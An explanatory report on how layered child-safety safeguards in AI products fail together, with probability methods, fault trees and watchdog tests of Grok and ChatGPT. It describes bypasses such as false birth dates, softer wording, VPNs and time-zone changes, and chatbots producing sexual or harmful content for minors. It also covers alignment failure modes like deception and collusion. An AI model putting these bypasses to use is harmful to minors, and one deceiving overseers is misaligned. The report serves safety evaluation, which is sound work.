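# Estimating how often layered safeguards in AI products fail together

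## What layered safeguards are, and why their failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Companies that offer AI chatbots, image generators and similar products to the public usually put several safeguards, or layers, between a user and a given harm. A chatbot's operator may estimate each user's age, move younger users to a restricted version, screen requests and answers, and limit who else can see the output. A safeguard stack is the set of layers between a user and one particular harm, in the order in which they act. Companies stack layers because one may stop what another lets through. If two layers each fail one time in ten, both will fail together one time in a hundred only if their failures are independent, and often they are not.

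### Four kinds of layer

An age gate is any check that sorts users into minors and adults, whether by stated birth date, behaviour, face scan or identity document. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes one that relies mainly on behaviour. A model estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, when its owner is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can confirm their age with a selfie. A miss is a minor treated as an adult, and a false alarm is an adult treated as a minor. The two errors need separate counts. OpenAI defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age, which should reduce misses but increase false alarms.

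A protective mode is a restricted version of the product for minors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a current example, with added protections around self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content. The mode misses when a minor using it receives something it is meant to withhold.

Content filters check individual requests or outputs. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish input filters, which classify the prompt before it reaches the model, from output filters, which classify the answer before it reaches the user. If someone asks an image generator for a sexualised picture of a classmate and receives it, every filter on that path has failed to block it.

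A sharing control is a setting or rule that limits who else can see what the product generates. For example, an image app might keep each new picture private until its maker publishes it. A miss occurs when someone who should not have access sees the content. Sharing controls matter for only some harms. They belong in the stack that keeps the classmate's picture from the rest of the school, but not in the one that keeps graphic text from a twelve-year-old reading alone.

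### Independence and conditional probability

Suppose testers write 1,000 requests that a product ought to block and run every one of them through two content filters, A and B. Filter A misses 100 and filter B misses 100. Each has a solo miss rate, the rate for a layer tested alone, of 10%. Those two figures leave open how many requests slip past both. To find out, the testers have to take the 100 requests that A missed and count B's misses among them. The share they find is a conditional probability, the probability that B misses given that A has missed, written P(B | A). The joint miss rate, meaning how often both layers miss on the same case, then follows from a rule without exceptions:

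P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Two events are independent if knowing that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other, so P(B | A) equals P(B). In that case, B misses 10 of the 100 requests that A missed, and the joint miss rate is 1%. If B instead misses exactly the same 100 requests as A, P(B | A) is 1, the joint miss rate is 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. Multiplying A's miss rate by B's conditional miss rate is correct, but people go wrong when they use B's solo miss rate instead.

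Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether failures are independent in gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. The test set held 560 actions that the gates should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them, so if their failures were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time. Both missed 29 actions, or 5.2%, nearly five times the prediction, although neither judge was a bad layer on its own. When a layer of fixed text-matching rules was paired with one judge, the joint miss rate was close to the product of their separate rates, so independence sometimes holds, at least roughly. The agent actions were written for testing, and no attacker was adapting to the gates, so the percentages should not be applied to a teen mode.

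Darapaneni and colleagues show how such a gap can arise, using an invented stack in which the model refuses 60% of a certain kind of attack, the input filter stops 70% and the output filter stops 50%. Multiplying the miss rates (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) gives 6% of these attacks getting through. They point out that layers from the same model family tend to fail together, and so do layers with the same gap in language coverage. If an input classifier cannot parse Telugu written in Latin letters, the output classifier probably cannot either, and miss rates measured in English no longer describe what gets through. They still consider the product the right starting point because it shows which attacks face only one layer. That seems a fair use of it, since a hidden instruction in a retrieved document never goes through the input filter, and one can see that without calculating correlations.

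A product's design can link the failures of its layers just as tightly. OpenAI automatically places users in the teen version when its system estimates that they are under 18 or when they state an age from 13 to 17. If a fifteen-year-old claims to be an adult and the age model also classifies them as one, they never enter the teen version. Its protections therefore miss every teenager the age gate misses, so its miss rate given a miss by the gate is 1, however well it works for the teenagers inside it.

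### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

An analyst who knows only the two solo miss rates can still say something. Write them p₁ and p₂. Whatever links the layers,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, gives a short proof of both limits. The cases that both layers miss are a subset of the cases that each layer misses, so the joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂. The share of cases that at least one layer misses equals p₁ + p₂ minus the joint rate. That share cannot exceed 1, so the joint rate must be at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

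The lower limit matters only for weak layers, because it is above zero only when two layers' miss rates add up to more than 100%. Two filters that miss 60% and 70% of cases must both miss at least 30% of them, since their rates add up to 130%. For two layers that each miss 10%, the lower limit is zero. The upper limit holds for any number of layers, so a stack's joint miss rate cannot exceed the miss rate of its best layer.

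If the analyst can argue that the layers could only be positively dependent, for example because they share a supplier or a maintenance history, Ferson and colleagues raise the lower limit on the joint miss rate to the product p₁p₂. Two layers that each miss 10% then have a joint miss rate between 1% and 10%. If both layers miss 1% instead, the range is 0.01% to 1%, so its ends differ by a factor of 100 rather than 10. As the individual layers improve, the joint miss rate therefore becomes more uncertain relative to its size.

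These limits apply only when both rates describe the same population of cases. Suppose an age gate misses 10% of minors, and a teen mode misses 2% of harmful requests when testers try it on accounts already in that mode. Suppose also that each minor makes one harmful request. The 10% of minors who get past the gate have no teen mode, so both layers miss all of their requests and the joint failure rate is 10%. The 2% rate is not an upper limit on this joint rate because it covers only accounts in teen mode. Across all minors, teen mode misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 11.8%, of harmful requests, so the upper limit is the gate's 10%.

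### The exact formula for two layers

One more number closes the gap between the limits. Score each layer 1 when it misses a case and 0 when it doesn't, and let ρ be the ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores. The average of each column is that layer's miss rate. The average of the two scores multiplied together is the joint miss rate, because the product is 1 only when both layers miss. Correlation is the joint rate minus p₁p₂, divided by the two standard deviations, and a column of zeros and ones with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Hence

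joint = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046. A correlation that many people would call moderate raises the rate from 1% to 4.6%. This value of ρ is plausible, since the figures for Yang's two judges give a ρ of about 0.43.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the formula to defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its own rules. They note that multiplying the failure rates is the special case ρ = 0, and that positive correlation doesn't make a second layer useless. In the worked example, the second layer still cuts the miss rate from 10% to 4.6%, though it would cut it to 1% if the layers were independent.

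The same formula is used in credit risk, with borrowers who default in place of safeguards that miss. According to lecture material from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, correlation has a much larger effect on joint risk when the single probabilities are very small. The same is true of safeguards. If ρ stays at 0.4 and both solo miss rates fall to 1%, the joint miss rate is 0.406%, about forty times the product of the two solo rates.

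Anyone using the formula should know where it stops working:

- It describes two layers that judge the same case side by side. Many stacks run in sequence, and as Alotaibi and Ahmed observe, a layer that rewrites the prompt changes the input to the next one.
- ρ cannot always reach 1. Ferson and colleagues show that for events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22 it can only lie between −0.339 and 0.831. The ceiling drops further as the rates move apart. If one layer misses 1% of cases and another misses 50%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.10, even when the weaker layer misses every single case that the stronger one misses. A low correlation can therefore hide complete coupling.
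- It covers pairs only. Give three layers solo miss rates of 10% each and let every pair miss 4.6% together. The rate at which all three miss could still be anything from zero to 4.6%.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Safety engineers were using the term "defence in depth" long before AI products existed. It means having several protections against the same failure, so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. The usual illustration is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice and its holes are the conditions under which it fails. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

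In this picture, the position of the holes matters as much as their size. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance for the car industry, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov call failure correlation the key factor in how much a diverse design gains. Their example is the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems they duplicated. On a smaller scale, the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* notes that a building's alarms, cameras and digital locks may all run off a single power supply.

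That post also points out that the Swiss cheese model assumes fixed holes and accidents that don't aim for them. An intelligent opponent can probe every layer for a path through all of them. A teenager who has learned which birth date and which wording get past a product's checks is doing this on a small scale, and a joint miss rate measured on ordinary use will understate how often such a user can get through.

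Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, brought the argument about correlation to AI safety research. Suppose harm occurs only if ten protections all fail, and each fails with probability 0.1. The probability of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The value of defence in depth therefore depends on how far the protections share failure modes, which Dung and Mai define as conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

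They studied alignment techniques, which are meant to keep highly capable AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, rather than product safeguards such as age gates. They rated seven techniques against seven failure modes, including sudden jumps in capability, systems that only pretend to share human goals, collusion between AI systems, and tasks whose results are as hard to evaluate as to produce. Three techniques that fit easily into current training had almost identical failure modes. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation (training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's judgements) share six of the seven, and reinforcement learning from human feedback shares all of those six except collusion. Other combinations looked better, such as debate between AI systems and representation engineering (altering a model's internal activations), which mostly have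 different weaknesses.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its ratings are judgements rather than measurements. In the table, one technique, iterated amplification, is marked as not prone to deception or collusion, although the accompanying text says it may be prone to both. A shared failure mode also does not give a value for ρ, because two techniques can both be vulnerable to a condition and still fail at different moments within it.

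Their advice on priorities does carry over to products: a less reliable protection that fails in different ways from the existing ones can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same ways. The formula for two layers supports this. If the first layer misses 10%, adding an independent layer that misses 20% gives a joint miss rate of 2%, while adding one that misses only 10% but has a correlation of 0.4 with the first gives 4.6%.

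### The order of work

To replace the multiplied figure with a credible one, an analyst first maps which layers depend on which, because a mode that switches on only after an age gate has worked needs different arithmetic from two filters side by side. The analyst then needs results from running every layer on the same cases, since separate tests of each layer cannot yield a conditional miss rate. With those results, the analyst can measure the joint miss rate and its uncertainty. The analyst can also look for the cause, which matters because cases that are hard for any layer need a different remedy from a component that two layers share. Where joint misses are too rare to count, common-cause models from reliability engineering can help fill in the estimate. The estimate also has to cover bad days, because an average over ordinary days leaves out events such as a faulty release that weakens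 several layers for many users at once. The operator can then decide whether to add a layer, change one or separate two. The last step is to check the estimate against what happens in use, and to do so again whenever a layer changes.

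## Two products whose protections for minors failed together

Between November 2025 and September 2026, Common Sense Media, an American watchdog group that rates technology for families, tested how well two popular chatbots protect minors. In both chatbots, several layers of protection failed, and a failed age gate kept other layers from acting.

### Grok's age gate, Kids Mode and public replies

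Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is also built into the social network X, formerly Twitter. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) covers the mobile app, the website and the @grok account, which answers people who tag it in posts on X. Testers used accounts for ages 13 to 17, on free and paid plans, with Kids Mode on and off. In the app, they gave true ages on some accounts and false ages on others. They tried no sophisticated jailbreaks, so an ordinary teenager could have gotten the same results.

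Grok's website never asked for an age, so anyone who opened it could use the adult companions (role-play characters, some of them sexually explicit) and settings such as "Sexy Mode" and "Conspiracy Mode". The app asked for an age but didn't verify it, so a teenager who entered an adult birth date got the full adult product. Grok's behavior didn't change when users mentioned classes, parents or being underage. It occasionally asked whether a user was 18, but the user only had to say yes to continue.

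Teenagers who gave their true age in the app got a narrower product, with ordinary chat, two children's voice modes, image generation on a paid plan, and one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. Even with Kids Mode on, testers could generate sexualised images. An account set to age 14 received a reply that described sexual assault as "regret sex", and another request produced a joke mocking obese people. Good Rudi became less safe as a conversation went on, and eventually replied in the adult companions' voices with explicit sexual content. A test of only short exchanges would not have caught this and would have underestimated the companion's miss rate.

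Replies from @grok on X can be public as soon as they appear, so little limited who saw the output. Common Sense Media also found that @grok, the route with the largest audience, had looser content rules than the app or the website. An account set to age 14 obtained specific guidance on violence and illegal drugs through @grok.

That combination did the most harm through images. From late December 2025, X users increasingly asked Grok to undress people in photographs posted on the site. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports an analysis by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh of what @grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The other five leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

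Oh counted images that the account had already posted, although Common Sense Media repeats her 6,700 an hour as a rate of requests. Every image she counted had passed any filters and reached the public, so filtering and sharing control had both failed wherever an image showed someone who had not agreed to it. Some of the images may have shown consenting adults, though, and the count excludes requests that Grok refused. The figure cannot be converted into a miss rate without the total number of requests that Grok should have blocked. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images made and spread on X in this period at 23,000 or more.

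### What xAI changed

xAI first moved image generation behind a paid subscription, by 9 January. According to TechSpot (2026), this stopped free users only when they made their request in a public reply to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by holding a finger on a picture in the X app, and the standalone Grok app had not changed at all.

X announced broader limits on 14 January, according to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing for all users, including paying ones. It also said it would block users from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. It called the restriction to paying subscribers an "extra layer of protection".

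Common Sense Media tried again on 15 January and found it still relatively easy to make revealing deepfakes, even with a free account. People got around the limits with less explicit wording, which gets past a filter that looks for certain phrases, or with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location and so gets past a block by country. One person can easily exploit both weaknesses, even though safeguards with different weaknesses usually fail together less often. The retest came a day after the announcement and may have caught a change that had not fully rolled out, although Common Sense Media says its testing confirmed the result repeatedly.

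The companies' public replies addressed few of these findings. The only reply to press questions at first was "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). X and xAI later blamed users' requests and "adversarial hacking". Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said in the watchdog's press release (2026) that what set Grok apart was "how the failures intersect".

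In late November 2026, X added its first parental controls, for users aged 13 to 17. Slashdot's *X Adds Its First Parental Controls for Teen Users* (2026) lists controls such as restricting direct messages, turning off sensitive media and requiring approval of new followers, which also makes the account private. They take effect only if the teenager agrees. X also says that teenagers' accounts are in a protected mode by default. These controls do limit sharing, but the list includes none for Grok's image tools, and a private account does little to protect a teenager whose photograph someone else already has. In the EU, a ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules of this kind or better enforcement of those it already had, and treats the European Commission's investigation of Grok as the test.

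### How ChatGPT decides who is a minor

ChatGPT's age gate is more elaborate than Grok's was, because OpenAI runs its age model as well as asking for a birth date. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics a person talks about as a signal, in addition to those OpenAI had described earlier. The prediction can change over time, so an account may move into the teen version after its owner has used the adult one. OpenAI then sends the owner an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults can verify their age through Persona, an outside identity service, with a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country.

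Two features of this design could make its checks fail together. First, the model uses stated age as a signal, so a teenager who enters a false birth date avoids the first check and may also push the model towards the wrong answer. Second, OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. A teenager who passed verification using an older sibling's face would therefore not be subject to age prediction again, whatever they wrote afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect".

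### A week of prompts from adult accounts

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of Common Sense Media, describes it in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) as a set of classifiers, prompts, settings and interface changes that apply to any account ChatGPT treats as a teenager's. It is not a separate model. The Institute tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and August, before the launch, and repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half of them before the launch.

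To test the age gate, the testers opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and outside school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. No account moved to the teen version. The testers then said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies took the stated age into account, and sometimes repeated it, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. Either the information in the conversation never reached the system that sets the mode, or that system gave it too little weight.

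The result is serious, but the sample is smaller than it looks. The gate classifies accounts, so 1,000 prompts from several accounts amount to only several trials. The model also uses an account's age and its pattern of use over time, and a week may be too short for those signals to build up, so a teenager with a year of chats might get a different result. Still, OpenAI's stated policy is to choose the safer experience when it is unsure, and a user repeatedly saying they are 13 should create some doubt.

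The teen version has a functional dependency on the age gate, meaning that by design it works only if the age gate has worked.

### Inside teen mode

The Institute's other tests used accounts already registered to teenagers. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts in advance and marked 201 that called for a crisis resource. Testers sent these from accounts set to age 13 and linked to a parent, before and after the launch, and scored each reply.

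| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| did at least one of these three things | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The averages combine large changes in opposite directions. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The share of replies with urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911", fell from 88% before the launch to 78% after it.

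Teen mode may not have caused the whole decline. The two rounds of testing came one after the other, so, as the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges, a change in the underlying model could have caused some or all of it. The Institute also did not calculate how closely its scorers agreed with one another. The results after the launch are firmer evidence than the change between rounds. About one reply in four offered no hotline, professional or medical resource where the psychiatrists wanted one, and ChatGPT fell short of the 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms that the Institute tracks.

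Other protections worked. ChatGPT refused every prompt for romantic or sexual role play both before and after the launch. It generally did not give methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating, and the clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound. In one series on eating disorders, it declined to name a minimum number of calories, refused to help hide symptoms from a parent, and correctly treated fainting and a fluttering heartbeat as signs of danger. Teenagers cannot turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content.

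Some limits were easier to get past. When asked to play out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT wrote that it would not, then continued the scene in its next sentence. Parents can set hours in which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from the message. Testers got around Quiet Hours, which shut the app down at times a parent chooses, by changing the device's time zone. Someone who knows these tricks could get past several of the parent's controls in one evening.

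### Parental alerts and the three-hour delay

A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems flag a conversation as high-risk. The alerts covered suicide, self-harm and violent activity, and OpenAI added eating disorders on 10 September. To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account before the first chat. They posed as four teenagers in crisis, in chats lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but the parent accounts received no alerts.

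The wider crisis tests produced four alerts. Before the launch, one account received two, the first three hours and the second three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, another account received two, each within an hour of the tests on that topic. Both accounts already had weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. The Institute concluded that alerts appear to depend on this accumulated history rather than on how serious a single disclosure is.

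OpenAI had a different explanation. When it reviewed a draft of the assessment, it told the Institute that two accounts must have been linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it has since added this to a help article. In *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the company said that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active, "making their findings inaccurate". According to the same story, Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and from other companies whose products it evaluates.

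The Institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion. Fowler (2026), who describes the tests from the Institute's side in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says that alerts also failed well beyond the delay OpenAI described.

OpenAI's objection does weaken the test, because a conversation of up to an hour, started soon after linking, would end before any alert was possible. The accounts linked for longer count against OpenAI's explanation, but the Institute does not say how many there were. The four successful alerts do not settle the question either. The accounts that received them had been in use for weeks, so either the time since linking or a history of troubling chats could explain the alerts. Testing an account that had been linked for a month and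 used only for homework would distinguish between the two explanations. By OpenAI's description, though, parents get no alerts for the first three hours or so after linking, and the company documented this only after the Institute's tests.

### What the cases prove

The two cases show most clearly that one failure can disable other layers. A false birth date in the Grok app removed the restrictions for under-18s, and the ChatGPT accounts that stayed in the adult version never received the teen protections. Both conclusions follow from how the products work and don't depend on statistics.

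It is harder to say how far the remaining failures were connected. Layers can often fail together just because each one is weak. If two independent layers each miss 80% of cases, both will miss the same case 64% of the time. Grok's website is an extreme example. It had no age check and let every minor through, so a minor getting in carried no information about what the content filters would do next. Much of what Common Sense Media found in Grok could be the result of weak layers rather than correlated ones. If so, the remedy would be to improve each layer, since making the layers more different from each other would not help much.

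Neither assessment gives a joint miss rate. The Grok assessment consists mainly of examples and doesn't count the attempts that produced nothing harmful. The ChatGPT assessment has counts, but for different layers under different conditions. Testers tried the age gate on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mostly with everyday talk about school. They scored crisis replies on accounts set to age 13, and they looked for the alert threshold on another group of new accounts. The units also differ, since the gate classifies an account, a crisis reply answers one prompt, and an alert may depend on weeks of conversation. Multiplying these rates would be wrong even if the layers were independent. The tests also had a different purpose. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes simulating the way young people actually use a product, which is a good way to discover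 failures.

The crisis replies do allow a comparison between multiplied rates and an actual joint rate, because testers checked each reply for a hotline, a specific professional and a general medical resource. Before the launch, 67% of replies lacked a hotline, 32% lacked a specific professional and 54% lacked a general medical resource. If these omissions were independent, 11.6% of replies would have lacked all three, but 23% did, about twice as many. After the launch, the same calculation gives 20.4%, and the actual figure was 26%. All three items come from a single reply by a single model, so the gap cannot be used to estimate the dependence between an age gate, a filter and a parental alert.

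## Mapping which layers depend on which

When the age gates in Grok and ChatGPT failed, other protections never switched on. An analyst can often find such a dependency in a product's design before running any tests, by naming one harm and drawing the ways it could come about. Engineers have two standard diagrams for this, the fault tree and the event tree.

### Naming the harm

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, called the top event. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) mentions a surprising number of cases in which analysts got this event wrong because they never checked it with the person who had to make the decision. NASA advises writing down what counts as success first, then defining failure as falling short of it. For example, if a cooling system needs at least two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, it fails when at least two pumps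 don't start or don't run that long.

"Teen safety fails" is too vague to be a top event. A usable one for an image app would be that a user under 18 asks for a degrading fake picture of a classmate, the app makes it, and at least one other user can see it. If the picture stays private, this event has not happened, even though the app should never have made it. An adult requesting the picture is a different event and needs its own tree, because the age gate and the protective mode play no part in it.

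The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) uses a telephone as an example. If the bell is too quiet, the system can be just the telephone on the desk, but if there is static on the line, it has to include the wires outside. In the image app, a pupil can take a screenshot and send it through another company's messaging service, which no sharing control in the app can prevent. The analyst can include or exclude that route, but has to record the choice.

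The other choice is how finely to break the system down. Vesely and colleagues recommend going down to failures for which data exist. NASA adds that the analyst should go further when two events might not be independent, for instance because two systems share a power supply. This applies to most safeguard stacks. An operator may have a usable estimate of a content filter's overall miss rate and still need to split the filter into its model, its rules and the age setting it reads, because other layers also use the age setting.

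### Fault trees

A fault tree works backwards from the top event in small steps. In NASA's example, no water comes out of a tap. The immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it, not that the water company has cut off the supply. The analyst settles that before looking at the next valve up the line. Someone who jumps straight to the basic causes can easily miss the place where two branches meet.

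Logic gates (no relation to age gates) connect each event to its causes. Under an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. Under an AND gate, all of them have to occur, as when an electrical circuit loses power only if two fuel cells and a battery have all failed. Suppose that the image app's age gate decides whether the protective mode is on, how strict the filter is and whether new pictures start out private. The tree then looks like this:

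- Another user can see the picture. This needs all three of the following:
  - The protective mode misses, either because the age gate took the user for an adult and the mode is off, or because the mode is on and lets the request through.
  - The content filter misses, either at its adult setting, because the age gate took the user for an adult, or at its stricter teen setting.
  - The sharing control misses, either with the adult default, because the age gate took the user for an adult, or with the teen default.

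The same age gate error appears three times, so treating it as three separate events would be a mistake. A lecture by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a similar example in which two pumps can each supply all the water a system needs, but both run on the same electricity supply. A power cut would stop both pumps, even though it looks as though two things have to go wrong.

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that produces the top event and includes no unnecessary failures. In the pump example, the power cut alone is a minimal cut set. The image app has two. In one, the age gate misses, and then the filter and the sharing control both miss at their adult settings. In the other, the age gate works, but the three remaining layers miss at their teen settings. Putting all four layers under one AND gate would wrongly rule out a correctly identified teenager making and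 sharing the picture.

The analyst calculates an AND gate's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its inputs, using conditional probabilities wherever one failure affects another. NASA's convention is to label the second input "B given the occurrence of A", which makes it harder to use B's overall rate by mistake.

A fault tree includes only the faults that someone considered realistic, and it describes one configuration of the product. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer hold once a prompt, policy or model changes, so the diagram should have a version number.

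### Event trees

An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, here a minor asking for the picture, and takes the layers in the order they act. University of Idaho teaching material calls such countermeasures intermediate events. At each layer, the tree splits into one branch where the layer works and one where it fails. Each branch has a probability conditional on what happened earlier along the path. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for the paths that end in harm. Adding them is valid because no case can follow two paths.

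In nuclear risk studies, each heading across the event tree names a safety system and, according to the NRC's glossary entry *Top event*, is also the starting point of a fault tree. The NRC's entry *Fault tree* covers operators' actions as well as equipment. Likewise, in an AI product, a moderator who has to approve a picture belongs in the fault tree along with the software.

NASA recommends a fault tree for finding the causes of a known harm and an event tree for following the consequences of a known starting event. A product with an age gate would be hard to analyze with only one of them, but the arithmetic is easier in an event tree because the layers' miss rates differ between the two sides of the gate.

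### The age gate in numbers

Suppose each minor using the image app asks for one such picture. The rates in this example are invented. The age gate misses 10% of minors. For them, the protective mode is off, the filter misses 50% of requests and the sharing control misses 80%. For the 90% whom the gate identifies correctly, the protective mode misses 10%, the filter 10% and the sharing control 5%.

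| Minors | Share | Mode misses | Filter misses | Sharing control misses | Contribution to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the age gate | 10% | 100% | 50% | 80% | 0.0400 |
| Identified by the age gate | 90% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.00045 |
| All | 100% | 19% | 14% | 12.5% | 0.0405 |

The top row contributes 0.10 × 1 × 0.50 × 0.80, and the row below it contributes 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05. These sum to a probability of harm of 0.0405, or about one request in 25.

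Now suppose the analyst has only the overall miss rates in the bottom row. Multiplying 0.19 by 0.14 by 0.125 gives 0.0033, which is twelve times too low. That would be the combined miss rate for a minor who faces three layers of average strength, but this app has no such minors. Most face three strong layers, and one in ten faces three weak or absent ones.

The estimate gets worse if the analyst also counts the age gate as a fourth barrier and multiplies by its 10% miss rate. The result is 0.00033, about 120 times too low. The overall rates already include the gate's misses, which account for 10 of the protective mode's 19 percentage points. The gate also never stops a picture; it only decides which version of the other layers a user gets. Its 10% belongs in the calculation only alongside the rates that apply after it has missed, as in the top row.

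Almost 99% of the harm falls in the top row, which covers minors whom the gate misses. If the operator made every layer perfect for the minors whom the gate identifies, the probability of harm would fall only from 0.0405 to 0.0400. A test run only on accounts already registered to teenagers would measure the row that accounts for about 1% of the harm.

The calculation assumes that the layers miss independently of one another within each row. If they don't, the limits that hold under any dependence still apply to each row. Among the minors whom the gate missed, the filter and the sharing control both miss between 30% and 50% of the time. Among the others, they both miss between 0% and 5% of the time. The probability of harm is therefore between 0.030 and 0.095. This range is wide, but even its lower end is nine times the multiplied figure of 0.0033, so knowing what the age gate controls is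 enough to rule that figure out without measuring correlation.

### Other ways in which layers depend on each other

Nuclear engineers would call the other layers' reliance on the age gate a functional input dependency. A typical example is a diesel generator with no fuel in its tank. NUREG/CR-5485, a 1998 guide to modelling common-cause failures written for the NRC, covers this and several other kinds of dependency, all of which have counterparts in AI products.

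Shared equipment is the easiest to overlook, because two layers can look quite different and still rely on the same part. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives an approximate formula for two barriers with a shared weakness:

both fail ≈ q + (1 − q) × p₁p₂

Here q is the probability that the shared cause defeats both barriers, and p₁ and p₂ are their separate failure rates when it doesn't. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of requests when running, and a shared configuration service switches both off for one request in a thousand. The joint miss rate is then about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the filters' own rates. The shared fault accounts for about nine-tenths of the joint misses.

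In a cascade, one component's failure causes another to fail. If a filter crashes and all its traffic moves to a backup, the backup may become overloaded and start letting requests through unchecked. Errors can also pass from one component to the next without anything crashing. Pan and colleagues describe an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, though no single part seems to have failed.

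A shared environment exposes several components to the same conditions. In a power station, these might include heat, smoke, vibration, or debris in the water that flows through every pump. For AI filters, the closest equivalent to the debris is probably the request itself, such as one in Telugu written in Latin letters. The remaining kind of dependency is human action. A technician can miscalibrate two instruments in one afternoon, and an employee trying to reduce complaints can weaken both a filter and a protective mode by relaxing a single policy setting.

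### Root causes and coupling factors

Suppose two valves fail because technicians set both of them using the same faulty procedure. NUREG/CR-5485 distinguishes the root cause of such failures from the coupling factor. The root cause is the error in the procedure, which explains why each valve failed. The coupling factor is the use of the same procedure on both valves, which explains why both failed. Correcting the procedure would have prevented both failures, while using it on only one valve would have limited the failures to that valve.

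An AI company might base both the protective mode's rules and the filter's rules on one policy document that fails to mention fake pictures of classmates. The omission is then the root cause of both layers' failure, and the shared document is the coupling factor. Adding the missing paragraph fixes this failure but leaves both layers exposed to the next omission. Having a different team write each set of rules would weaken the coupling but make the rules somewhat less consistent.

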